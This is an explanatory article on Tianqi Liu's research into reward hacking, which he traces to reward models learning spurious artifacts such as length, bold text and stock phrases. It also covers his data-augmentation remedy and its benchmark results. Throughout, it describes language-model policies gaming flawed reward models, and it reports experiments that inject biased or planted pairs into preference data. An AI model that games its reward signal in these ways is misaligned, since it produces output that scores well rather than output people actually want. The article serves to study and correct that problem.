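# Tianqi Liu's view of reward hacking as spurious features learned by reward models

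## What does Tianqi Liu say causes reward hacking, and on what evidence?

Tianqi Liu is a researcher at Google DeepMind who works on training language models from human preferences. He is first and corresponding author of a 2024 paper on robust reward models, and he helped develop two earlier preference-training methods.

Developers commonly turn a raw language model into an assistant by collecting human comparisons. People read two responses to one prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, which gives a *preference pair*. A *reward model* is a second network that learns from many such pairs to predict which response people would prefer. In the usual design, the Bradley-Terry model, the network gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

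$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the chosen responses are predicted as likely winners. The formula doesn't restrict what a score can be based on, so the model can use any property of the responses that helps predict the label. Liu mostly uses a pairwise variant, which takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability directly.

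The *policy* is the language model that learns to produce the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train it to score well on the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL here measures how far the policy's output has moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Two simpler methods avoid reinforcement learning. Best-of-N doesn't train the policy; it draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy with a classification loss on preference pairs, which can be labeled by people or by a reward model. Reward hacking occurs when reinforcement learning or either of these methods raises the reward model's score without giving people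 what they want, as in the familiar case of padded responses.

### The diagnosis

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, attribute reward hacking to how reward models learn. They distinguish two reasons a person may prefer one of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. One is a contextual signal, $s(x,y_1,y_2)$, meaning that the response answers the prompt better. The other is an artifact, $a(y_1,y_2)$, which is visible in the responses alone, such as length, bold type, bullet points, emojis or a stock opening like "Sure, here is the response:".

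Liu and coauthors give two reasons why ordinary training cannot distinguish signal from artifacts. First, both responses in a pair are always on topic, so neither can be ruled out just for not fitting the prompt, and a reward model can ignore the prompt and still predict well. Second, no one can list all the artifacts, so correcting for the known ones leaves the others in place. They give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the winning responses are longer, where a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In the data they actually trained on, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer. Counting tokens would give only about 60% accuracy on that set, so length can be only part of what the model learned.

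Liu shares this view with the paper's 17 other authors. In their slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Liu, Xiong and colleagues likewise say that the reward model struggles to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from artifacts that do not, because response pairs always belong to a specific prompt. They also name limited model size, limited data and the difference between the responses a reward model trains on and those it later scores as causes. They acknowledge that human raters lean towards longer answers, so some of the bias is already in the labels.

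### From restraining the policy to repairing the reward model

Liu had encountered the length problem a year earlier, as third author of *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced a method that raises the probability of a preferred text over a rejected one until a set margin separates them. It tested the method on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of forum posts with summaries written by the posters. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which compares two summaries at a time, was used both to label the training data and to judge the results. The starting model's summaries averaged 23.57 words and beat the human-written ones in 44.96% of the ranking model's comparisons. After SLiC-HF training, the summaries averaged 37.96 words and won 86.21% of comparisons.

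Length and score rose together, so we can't tell from those numbers alone whether the longer summaries were better. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the ranking model and trained directly on human pairs, length kept increasing without leveling off, although the loss fell as expected. They suspected this happened because other models had written the summaries in those pairs, which may have differed too much from what their own model would produce. They also ran a human comparison that controlled for length by grouping summaries by their length relative to the original summary. Raters still favored SLiC-HF over its starting model, so length did not explain all of the gain. SLiC-HF also beat an earlier RLHF summarizer 66% to 34% with slightly longer summaries (36.9 words against 33.0), but the two were about level when length was controlled.

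Later that year Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, known as RSO, put the blame on excessive trust. Best-of-N suffers from reward hacking, they write, "because it trusts the reward model too much without any regularization". Their alternative starts from the policy that solves the RLHF objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

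To approximate it, they draw 64 candidate responses from the starting policy and accept each with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. They stop after accepting eight, have the reward model label pairs of these, and train the policy on the labeled pairs. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the reward model affects which candidates are accepted. At zero, only the top scorers are accepted, which is best-of-N. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, every candidate is accepted, so the sample is the same as one drawn directly from the starting policy. A candidate scoring one point below $r_{\max}$ has a 14% chance of acceptance at $\beta = 0.5$ and an 82% chance at $\beta = 5$.

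They found that 0.5 worked best among the values 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. But they measured this by win rate on the same reward model, so the test shows little about how trustworthy that model was.

The later diagnosis changes how one result in the paper can be read. Liu and colleagues scored each policy with the "proxy" reward model from their own pipeline, a separate "gold" reward model, and a large language model acting as judge. The table shows win rates (%) against the reference summaries on Reddit TL;DR for the hinge loss that SLiC uses and the logistic loss that DPO uses.

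| Source of training pairs | Loss | Proxy reward | "Gold" reward | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | Hinge (SLiC-direct) | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 |
| Human pairs | Logistic (DPO) | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 |
| Starting policy's samples | Hinge | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 |
| Starting policy's samples | Logistic | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 |
| RSO samples | Hinge | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 |
| RSO samples | Logistic | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 |

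In each comparison, both reward models favor the hinge loss and the judge favors the logistic loss. The gap is widest on human pairs. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking without explaining it further. The "gold" model had learned from the same human data as the proxy. If both learned the same artifact from that data, both would overrate the same summaries, and a judge without that training might not. Neither policy in the top two rows was trained against a reward model, and the proxy only helped to pick the best checkpoint. Whatever the hinge-loss policy had in common with the two reward models therefore probably came from the human pairs.

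This interpretation was made after the fact, and LLM judges have their own biases. On a second dataset, of assistant dialogues, the hinge loss did worse than the logistic loss on all three measures, so there was no disagreement between the measures to explain. But a few months later, a Google team saw the same effect more directly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared an evaluator trained on the same preferences as their reward models with one that was not, and found more hacking when they used the second.

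In 2023, the remedy still seemed to be keeping the policy close to its starting point. The plain hinge loss has no term for this. When Liu and colleagues added one, the scores on human pairs fell to 83.93 (proxy) and 76.43 ("gold"), while the judge's figure rose to 66.63. All three were close to DPO's. But such a term also holds the policy back where the reward model is right, and it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues instead change the reward model's training data, adding responses from other prompts so that artifacts stop predicting the label.

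### What other groups found about length and format

The case for this diagnosis relies heavily on studies from outside Liu's team. They date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards, so their exact figures are out of date.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions labeled by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). They then grouped outputs by length into 20-token buckets and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. Gains within a bucket cannot come from writing more. These gains made up 2.0% of the total reward increase on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. Length may explain less of the increase on Stack because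 outputs there were already near the length limit when training began.

They also dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Simulated human judges preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. A further control suggests that the judges were not simply favoring longer texts. Taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer texts than the length-only reward on both datasets, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length under a KL penalty seems to have changed the writing in other ways.

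Singhal and colleagues tried penalties, caps and stronger restraint during policy training, but outputs still grew longer than at the start. They concluded that the reward models were the main source of the length bias, which is the finding that matters for Liu's argument. In the preference data, the longer response won only 56% to 63% of the time, yet the correlation between length and reward ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the data by length did not reliably help. On RLCD, it only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding pairs that matched a response to the prompt against a response to a different prompt lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a similar method a year later.

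Averaging reward models does not remove all of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size from different random seeds and combined them in groups of five. The ensembles outperformed single models but had the same biases. On a summarization task, training against an ensemble doubled the length of summaries, even though preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On a dialogue task, the share of responses containing lists rose from about 8% to roughly 50%. Errors that persist across seeds probably come from something the models share, and the preference data is the obvious candidate.

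Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended the work to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. Two of them, Wei Xiong and Lichang Chen, also co-wrote *RRM*. The team built pairs of responses that differed in a single feature, so an unbiased judge should pick each side half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version in 89.5% of cases and the emoji version in 86.75%. One open reward model, trained on a mixture of the same eight sources that Liu and colleagues used, picked the bold version in 95.5% of cases but the emoji version in only 15%.

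The clearest evidence that the data causes the bias is an injection test by Zhang and colleagues. They started with a preference set without lists and added pairs in which the response with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. With a fifth as many, it rose to 71.5%. The two responses in each injected pair differed only in the list, so the model learned the cue more efficiently than it would from natural data. DPO then made the policy use bold and lists even more, including when the reward model was trained without injected pairs.

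### Why training picks up the cue

*RRM* shows that a reward model can learn artifacts, but it explains less about when one will. By 2025 others had taken up the general idea. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy as one problem of shortcuts. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) presented a proof for a simplified case at the ICML conference, in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*.

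They describe each response by a list of numbers. Some are causal, meaning that they determine how good the response is, and the rest are spurious. If the policy weights these features linearly, DPO becomes logistic regression on the difference between the chosen and the rejected response. A Bradley-Terry reward model with a linear score is the same regression, so the result bears on Liu's claim too. As long as the scores stay small, the learned weights can be solved for. With one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

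$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses in a feature and $\Sigma$ is the average product of two such differences. The weight is zero only if the two terms on top cancel or both vanish. Moya and colleagues call the $\mu_s$ term mean spurious bias: chosen responses are longer on average, as in Liu's example of counting tokens. The $\Sigma_{cs}$ term is correlation leakage, and it can operate even when chosen and rejected responses show the feature equally often.

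Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models came to favor lists, even though lists were about as common in the rejected responses as in the preferred ones. Averages alone do not explain this. Leakage might, if answers with lists tended to have weaker content and still won half the time, but nobody has measured whether that was so. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest instead that training carries the policy far from the original data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

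Neither term shrinks as the dataset grows. The companion post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports a neural network whose accuracy stayed at about 25% when the spurious correlation was reversed, whether it had trained on 2,000 or 128,000 pairs. The proof also assumes that labels depend only on the causal features, so a reward model could learn to favor long answers even if the raters don't.

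Weight on a spurious feature does no harm as long as the feature keeps the statistics it had in training. Moya and colleagues mainly consider changes at deployment, but in RLHF the policy can cause the change itself by producing more and more of the feature. Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to label them at random. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that chose between hotels. When the spurious correlations were reversed, accuracy fell from 92% to 64% with ordinary DPO, but only to 87% with ties. Liu and colleagues also include ties in their augmented data, though they arrived at the idea differently. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) showed that some ties correct more than others, and that a smaller, well-chosen set reduces reliance on spurious features by a similar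 amount.

The hotel data were synthetic, with a near-perfect correlation built in, and Moya and colleagues leave broader tests on natural preferences for later. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used a real preference set in *Patterning in Practice*. They retrained the same 9-billion-parameter base model on the same pairs, changing only how much each pair counted. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test cases where style points away from the correct answer, and fell by about as much where style points towards it.

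## How does his method separate artifacts from real preference?

Liu and colleagues keep the reward model's design unchanged and add pairs of responses to its training data. These pairs reuse existing responses, so nobody has to write or rate anything new. The team starts from a causal graph to decide which pairs to add and how to label them.

### The causal graph

The method uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps determine the second. The graph begins with the prompt $X$ and the two responses, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. All three have arrows to the contextual signal $S$, but only the responses have arrows to the artifact $A$. The label $C$ is 1 when people prefer $Y_1$ and 0 when they prefer $Y_2$. An arrow runs from $S$ to $C$, and the question is whether another runs from $A$ to $C$.

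$S$ and $A$ are each a single number, and Liu and colleagues assume that together they capture everything that affects the label. $A$ includes everything visible without the prompt, so the method needs no list of artifacts. But this means $A$ also includes good qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as fluent or safe writing.

The missing arrow is a goal for the reward model. It is not a description of human raters, and it doesn't rule out a correlation. If fuller answers are both longer and better, longer answers will win more often even when length has no influence of its own. A missing arrow implies two narrower things:

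- Once the responses are fixed, $A$ carries no further information about $C$.
- Once $S$ is fixed, $A$ carries no further information about $C$.

The first condition rules out almost nothing, because fixing the responses also fixes their length and format. Under the second, among pairs where one response beats the other on substance by the same margin, the longer response should win no more often than the shorter.

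### When both explanations fit the data

Proposition 3.1 in the paper holds that ordinary training data cannot always reveal whether the arrow from $A$ to $C$ exists. Leaving out a noise term, the proof supposes that the label follows

$$P(C=1) = \sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$$

where $\beta_a = 0$ means that there is no arrow. Now let $S$ and $A$ be perfectly correlated, so that $A = kS + m$ for some constants $k$ and $m$. The no-arrow model can then be rewritten with a weight of 1 on the artifact:

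$$\sigma(\beta_s S + \alpha) = \sigma\big((\beta_s - k)\,S + A + (\alpha - m)\big)$$

If $\beta_s = 3$ and $A = 2S$, for instance, then $3S$, which ignores the artifact, and $S + A$, which relies on it, make the same prediction for every pair. No amount of data of this kind would distinguish the two formulas.

One extreme case like this is enough to settle a claim about what "always" happens, but real preference data, including Liu's, are far less extreme. With an imperfect correlation $\rho$, a regression that could observe both quantities would separate their effects given enough data. The variance of its estimated weights grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.9 requires about five times as much data as no correlation. A reward model has a harder task because it cannot observe $S$ and must learn to judge quality from the text, whereas length is easy to learn. The later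 proof by Moya and colleagues supports the general worry better because it doesn't require a perfect correlation.

The extreme case suggests a remedy. $S$ depends on the prompt and $A$ doesn't, so the two can always vary together only while each pair of responses stays with its own prompt. Moving a pair to a different prompt changes $S$ but not $A$.

### Building the new pairs

Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice and line up both shuffled copies with the original, so each example gets two random partners. For instance, a question about boiling an egg might be matched with a request for a haiku and a question about inflation. The three examples contain six responses, which make 15 pairs. Combining each pair with all three prompts would give 45 cases, but the team keeps only the 15 that use the original example's prompt. They label these cases based on which responses are on topic.

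| Pair under the egg prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen egg answer and rejected egg answer | 1 | The original human choice |
| Chosen egg answer and an off-topic response | 4 | The egg answer wins |
| Rejected egg answer and an off-topic response | 4 | The egg answer wins |
| Two off-topic responses | 6 | Tie |

The third row assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This assumption fails when people rejected the response as unsafe. Singhal and colleagues' earlier random pairing used only pairs of this kind, in which the rejected response is ranked above a preferred response to some other prompt. The lower-ranked response in these pairs tends to be longer, so they bias the reward model against length, whereas the full set of eight mixed pairs is balanced.

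The six ties include one between the two haikus written for the same prompt and one between the two answers on inflation. Every example serves once as a first partner and once as a second, so each pair that people labeled appears twice more in the data as a tie. The reward model is therefore trained on the same two responses, with the same lengths and formatting, under three prompts, only one of which has a winner to predict.

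For a tie, the target is a 50% chance of winning. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, write out a usual way to train towards such a target, which counts the pair as half a win for each side:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and the loss is lowest when the gap is zero. Liu's pairwise model outputs a probability directly, so it can take a target of 50% unchanged. Standard Bradley-Terry training has no label for a tie, so Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to add a penalty on the squared gap between the scores when they rebuilt Liu's method in that form in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*.

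### Keeping the pairs that the first model gets wrong

Liu and colleagues create fourteen new pairs for each of 700,000 originals, or 9.8 million in total, but most of them are too easy to teach the model much. To filter them, the team first trains an ordinary reward model on the original data and uses it to score a random half of the new pairs. They keep a pair only if the predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the target. For a mixed pair, this means the first model gave the on-topic response a probability of 80% or less. For a tie, it means the model gave either response a probability of 70% or more. They keep about 1.7 million pairs, roughly a third of those scored. They add these to the originals and train the robust reward model on the resulting 2.4 million pairs, using the same recipe as before.

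Besides saving computing time, the filter mostly keeps pairs where the first model's reliance on artifacts misled it. In a tie that survives the filter, neither response answers the prompt, yet the first model strongly preferred one of them. That preference must come mostly from the responses themselves, so it is a fairly direct measure of how much the model relies on artifacts.

### What happens to length as a cue

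Take Liu's 80% example again, and leave the filter aside for now. In the eight mixed pairs, the winner is the on-topic response whatever its length. Four of these pairs match a chosen response with another chosen one or a rejected response with another rejected one, so neither side tends to be longer. Two match an on-topic chosen response with an off-topic rejected one, where the winner tends to be longer, and the last two do the reverse. Over the whole dataset these tendencies cancel, and the longer response wins 50% of mixed pairs. A model that always picks the longer response is then right in

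$$\frac{0.8 + 8 \times 0.5}{9} \approx 53\%$$

of the pairs that have a winner. It also names a winner in all six ties, where there is none. A cue that used to give 80% accuracy is now barely better than a coin flip.

Filtering further shifts the balance toward pairs in which the shorter response wins. If the first model favors longer responses, the mixed pairs it misjudges will mostly be those in which the off-topic response is longer, and the filter tends to keep these pairs. This fits Liu and colleagues' report that the chosen responses in their final training set are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

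### Does the arrow disappear?

According to Proposition 3.2, a reward model trained on the original data plus the new pairs has no causal arrow from $A$ to $C$. The proof is by contradiction. If the arrow existed, the two independence conditions would fail, which would contradict how the new pairs were built.

That argument covers the new pairs, whose labels follow a rule that ignores artifacts. It doesn't cover the original pairs, which remain in the training set with their human labels. Length predicts those labels exactly as well as it did before. Three simple rules show what this allows, again with the 80% figure and before filtering:

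| Rule | Original pair | Eight mixed pairs | Six ties | Correct among pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer response | 80% | 50% | All wrong | 53% |
| Pick the on-topic response; if both are on topic, guess | 50% | 100% | All right | 94% |
| Pick the on-topic response; if both are on topic, pick the longer | 80% | 100% | All right | 98% |

The third rule fits every new label and still uses length whenever both responses are on topic. It also performs better than the second rule, so training would tend to favor it. When a reward model scores a policy's outputs, both responses are nearly always on topic.

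Checking whether a response is on topic is unlikely to show which response was preferred in the original pairs either. Lu and colleagues built a score for how well the prompt can be reconstructed from a response. The score was higher for the chosen response in only 48.7% of 300 pairs, which is no better than chance. To rank such pairs, a reward model has to use something else, which may be the quality of the answer or an artifact.

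Srivastava and colleagues, most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, make a related objection. They argue that contrasts with off-topic responses teach a reward model basic relevance but not the finer differences between two relevant answers. In their own method, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one quality, such as factuality, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs. They keep ties under unrelated prompts, much like Liu's, but they also tried ties between on-topic answers, in which the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style. These pairs directly address the gap in Proposition 3.2, although the rewrites did not match the content perfectly.

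How closely a trained model follows the third rule depends on how flexibly it can use length. Suppose it had to give length the same weight whatever the topic, and topic alone decided the mixed pairs. Then one original pair would pull the longer response's chance of winning towards 80%, and six ties would pull it towards 50%. The best compromise is $(0.8 + 6 \times 0.5)/7$, or about 54%, so length would barely affect on-topic pairs either. A large network can vary this weight and learn to count length only when both responses fit the prompt. But it may not learn this distinction cleanly, since the same parameters handle both kinds of pair.

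There is only indirect evidence on whether the correction carries over to comparisons between responses written for the same prompt. In Liu and colleagues' best-of-N tests, every candidate was written for its prompt, and the robust model still chose shorter responses than the ordinary one, so at least part of the correction seems to carry over. Srivastava and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, a preference set in which chosen responses are longer on average. On held-out pairs from the same set, the ordinary pairwise model was right 74.55% of the time and the robust one 75.20%. If the robust model had only stopped using length, its accuracy should have fallen, so it either still used length to some degree or had become better at judging content.

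A cleaner test would compare long and short versions of the same on-topic answer. Rewriting an answer with a language model tends to change more than its length, so comparing the rewrite with the original would mix the effect of length with the effects of other changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) rewrite twice, so that both versions they compare have been rewritten. Lu and colleagues adopted this method. They lengthened each answer, shortened the result again, and checked which version a reward model scored higher. They tested an ordinary reward model and their own, but not Liu's.

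### Corrections for length alone

Earlier methods dealt with length by name. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, or heads, on top of shared features. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the two to human preferences and adds a second loss,

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. This loss is lowest when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. A further term pushes the weights of the two heads to be perpendicular, and normalizing the weights stops the quality head from meeting these demands by shrinking to zero. During reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues throw the length head away and reward the policy with $r^Q$ alone.

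Liu and colleagues, who include ODIN author Lichang Chen, describe ODIN as a special case of their framework with a single, observed artifact, but it fits only loosely. In their graph, reward and length can be correlated when better answers happen to be longer, and must be independent only once quality is fixed. ODIN removes the overall correlation, which could also remove some of the signal about real quality. Its reward model is still more accurate when the preferred response is the longer one. On test pairs, it was right 82.4% of the time when people chose the longer response and 45.4% when they chose the shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for an ordinary reward model.

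DPO on human pairs has no separate reward model to repair. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that it lengthens responses all the same. In one set of assistant dialogues, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the others 75.7, yet plain DPO produced answers about twice as long. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and derive the matching DPO loss, in which $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

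$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

When the chosen response is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one of the values they used, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter than the loser gets nearly three times the gradient weight at the start of training as a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer. The developer has to choose $\alpha$, and the penalty per token is the same whether or not the prompt calls for a long answer. Liu's method needs no such term in policy training. It affects DPO through the labels, since the robust reward model selects the best and worst of the policy's own responses to form the training pairs.

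Both corrections work only for an artifact that someone has identified and can measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists many others in current reward models, including a preference for redundant whitespace and for invented supporting details, and argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization pressure elsewhere. This favors a method that also covers artifacts no one has identified. But ODIN and the length penalty act directly on pairs in which both responses are on topic, whose labels Liu's augmentation leaves unchanged.

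## How well does the method work?

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open chat model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They used it to train an ordinary reward model on the 700,000 original pairs and a robust reward model (RRM) on the augmented set. They compared how often each reward model picks the better of two responses and how good a policy it produces. Both models date from 2024, and smaller ones now score higher, so the gap between their scores matters more than either score.

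### Accuracy of the reward model

RewardBench is a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a point when it rates the better response higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Category | Ordinary reward model (%) | RRM (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | −1.26 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | +14.03 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | +5.36 |
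| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | −3.96 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 | +3.54 |

Chat Hard accounts for the whole average gain. Over the other three categories, the two models average 90.30% and 90.34%. The ordinary model was barely better than guessing on Chat Hard, where many pairs contain a plain, correct answer and a polished answer to a slightly different request. A model that relies on polish would fail on such pairs, as Liu's diagnosis predicts. But these pairs also resemble the augmented data, in which the off-topic response always loses, so RRM was trained on examples similar to the test.

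Liu and colleagues suggest that RRM's Reasoning score fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, where developers could check answers directly instead of using a reward model. That would explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell by four points.

The gain was smaller when they repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 71.01% to 72.25%, or 1.24 points (the paper's caption gives 1.75). Chat Hard accuracy rose from 42.54% to 49.01%, which is no better than guessing. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that no score on a fixed test set can prove that a bias is gone, so the policies are the more important test.

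### How the policies were scored

For best-of-N, Liu and colleagues sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it. For DPO, they sampled five responses per prompt, used the reward model to compare all ten pairs, and trained Gemma-2-9b-it to prefer the best response to the worst.

They used two benchmarks, both with a large language model as judge. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations that the judge scores out of 10. AlpacaEval-2 has 805 prompts. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that AlpacaEval-2's raw win rate is the average probability that a GPT-4 judge prefers the policy's response to one written by GPT-4.

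Because the judge tends to favor longer responses, AlpacaEval-2 also has a length-controlled win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the calculation: a logistic regression separates the effect of length from the effect of quality, and the length difference is then set to zero. In simplified form, the regression is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + \lambda d)$$

where $d$ is how much longer the policy's response is than GPT-4's, $\lambda$ is the judge's taste for length, and $q$ is everything else. The length-controlled win rate is the average of $\sigma(q)$. If a policy has $q = 0$ and its extra length adds 0.5, for example, its raw win rate is 62% and its length-controlled rate is 50%.

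| Reward model | Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 | 8.44 |
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.87 | 50.14 | 3,072 | – |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.68 | 53.19 | 1,770 | – |
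| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 | – |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 | – |

For comparison, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's length-controlled win rate rose from 59.39% to 80.90% after the study's training.

### How much of the gain is length

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2.2 points. The raw gain could be due to chance, because each raw win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points with 805 prompts.

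The small raw gain is consistent with a real improvement, because RRM's policy did at least as well with responses 29% shorter, even though the judge favors length. But the estimated size of the improvement depends on how well the regression isolates the effect of length. Liu and colleagues describe length-controlled scoring as equivalent to their approach for the length artifact, so this measure is especially well suited to showing their method's strengths. The table also omits Gemma-2-9b-it's score before DPO, so readers can't tell whether part of the gap comes from the ordinary reward model making the policy worse.

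The best-of-64 results are stronger evidence. The raw win rate rose by 5.4 points while the responses became 41% shorter. Going from 8 to 64 candidates is a harder test of the reward model, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that exploits its mistakes. That increase added 15.1 points to RRM's length-controlled win rate but only 3.7 to the ordinary model's.

The length correction affected RRM's best-of-N results and its DPO policy differently, which is puzzling because their responses had similar average lengths (1,770 and 1,723 characters). The correction raised the DPO policy's win rate by 9 points, but lowered the best-of-8 win rate by 5.5 and left the best-of-64 win rate almost unchanged. The correction works prompt by prompt, so it can differ even when average lengths are similar, but Liu and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

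RRM again beat the ordinary version when the smaller reward models ranked responses from the 9-billion-parameter model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 44.21% to 54.37% with 8 candidates, about the same gain as at the larger size, and from 47.32% to 60.42% with 64, a smaller gain than at the larger size. RRM's gain on RewardBench was only 1.24 points, which suggests that RewardBench accuracy is a poor predictor of how a reward model affects a policy. With 8 candidates, the small RRM also beat the large one, 54.37% to 47.68%.

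### Comparison with ODIN and with RRM without ties

ODIN, which corrects only for length, matches RRM on MT-Bench. RRM is slightly ahead on the first turn (8.70 against 8.66) and behind on the second (7.87 against 8.13). On AlpacaEval-2, RRM leads by 4.2 points in the length-controlled score and by 6.2 in the raw score, though its longer responses may account for some of the raw lead. The length-controlled lead is better evidence that a general correction achieves something a length correction doesn't, but it comes from a single training run of each method.

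Removing the ties from the augmented data made almost no difference. The length-controlled win rate fell by 0.8 points, the average length changed by one character, and the MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit in these tests must therefore come from the pairs of an on-topic and an off-topic response. This is surprising, since a tie between two off-topic responses is the most direct way to teach a reward model that an artifact alone should not raise the reward.

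### Planted artifacts

None of these benchmarks separates the effect of an artifact from the quality of the answer, so Liu and colleagues planted an artifact. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and trained both kinds of reward model on the result. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the phrase to each with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and counted how often the winning response contained it. A reward model that ignored the phrase would choose responses containing it about as often as they occurred in the pool.

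The ordinary model chose responses with the phrase more often than RRM did. In a second test, Liu and colleagues put 10% of the chosen responses in bold and then added an emoji to 10%. They tested only the emoji, and the ordinary model again chose responses with it more often than RRM did. They published both results as curves without exact figures.

The method should help because it makes the phrase a much weaker predictor of which response wins. In the original data, when a training pair has a winner and only one response contains the phrase, the response with the phrase always wins. Once the augmented pairs are added, and before filtering, it wins about 56% of the time.

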